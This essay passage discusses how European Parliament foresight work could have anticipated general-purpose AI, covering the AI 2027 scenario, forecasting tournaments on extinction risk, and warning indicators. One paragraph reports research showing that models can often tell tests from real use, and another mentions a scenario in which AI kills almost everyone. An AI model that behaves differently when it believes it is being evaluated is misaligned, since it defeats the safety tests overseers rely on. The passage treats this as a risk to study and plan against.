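A darker and more speculative scenario has been fairly accurate so far. In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story in which AI companies automate their own research. In one of its two endings, AI kills almost everyone. US Vice-President JD Vance said the following month that he had read it. In early 2026 the writers checked their predictions for 2025 and found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in the story. They had the direction right and had given enough dates for people to catch the error in pace, but these results don't show how likely the fatal ending is.

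Estimates from experts would have given MEPs the probabilities that the scenarios lacked. In 2022 the US-based Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting tournament on risks to humanity. The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, while the median "superforecaster" (a person with a record of accurate predictions) put it at 0.38%. Months of debate did little to bring the two groups' estimates closer.

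In 2025 the institute checked the tournament's short-term forecasts and found that both groups had underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts had given it 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July 2025. People who had done better on short-term questions didn't hold consistently different views on extinction from those who had done worse. An MEP can learn from such estimates that informed people take a risk seriously, but not which of two very different numbers to use.

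Warning indicators avoid part of this problem because they don't depend on getting the date right. Legislators agree in advance to revisit a subject if a certain event occurs. In another Forecasting Research Institute project, also published in 2025, biology and security experts put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%. They thought it would rise to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving. Most didn't expect that before 2030, but tests suggested that an OpenAI model had already done it by spring 2025. A government that planned around the expected date would have been at least five years late. Watching the test results would have alerted it at once.

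Indicators can also fail, especially if the AI behaves differently during tests. Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, asked models to distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best model scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92. A good result on a safety test may therefore be weaker evidence of safety than it seems.

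Indicators would have been the most useful addition to STOA's study, mainly because they are cheap to monitor and don't require MEPs to agree about the distant future. For example, Parliament could have asked STOA to report back when a single program passed school exams in several subjects, which would have prompted a review by 2023. But to choose that indicator, someone would first have had to consider general ability worth tracking.

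### A language model in the six steps

A general-purpose language model is a good test of the method, because some of the ingredients existed in 2015. That year Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le of Google published *A Neural Conversational Model*, which described a program that learned to converse from examples. One version learned from an IT helpdesk and could talk a user through some technical problems. Another learned from film subtitles and, when asked about the purpose of life, answered, "to serve the greater good". It often contradicted itself. Suppose, however, that someone had proposed a STOA study of what such programs might become by 2050, when they might write, translate, program and give advice on almost any subject.

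If the panel read the definition of cyber-physical systems strictly, it would exclude a model that produces only text at the first step, the choice of topic. But it might still include such a model as a component, reasoning that care robots will need to talk.

The horizon scan would have experts in separate fields each describe one use of a general-purpose program. The healthcare expert would describe a program that answers patients' questions, and the farming expert one that identifies potato blight from a farmer's description. The manufacturing expert would mention a program that writes instructions for machines, and the security expert one that writes convincing fraudulent emails. Each description might be accurate, and none would be very alarming. But none of the papers would include the most important fact about the program, which is that it does all four jobs.

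The envisioning workshop would be the best chance to recover this fact. Social scientists would probably think of lonely people who prefer the program's company, and of pupils who let it write their essays. Each expert would have come prepared to talk about a different machine, but if one of the social scientists asked whether they were all talking about the same program, the discussion could turn to what else it might learn to do and who could stop it.

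That question would let the scenario writers cover several systems in one story, instead of putting a talking robot in one and a helpful tractor in another. They could write a story in which a company updates its model overnight, and by morning a heart patient's robot has become more insistent, a farmer is getting different advice and a factory has stopped, but nobody knows whether these events are connected.

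The lawyers could have raised many questions about either version, such as whether software counts as a product, who is liable for bad medical advice, and whether a company may train a program on other people's books. They would have had more trouble with the ability to do many different jobs, since no EU law dealt with it. They could have recommended a new law, as the briefing's approach allowed, or added this ability to the concerns that law couldn't address.

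Finally, the unit would send its briefing to the eight committees that van Woensel and colleagues had in mind. Most of the lawyers' questions would fall within those committees' remits, but the pupils and their essays would not, because the committee on culture and education wasn't among them.
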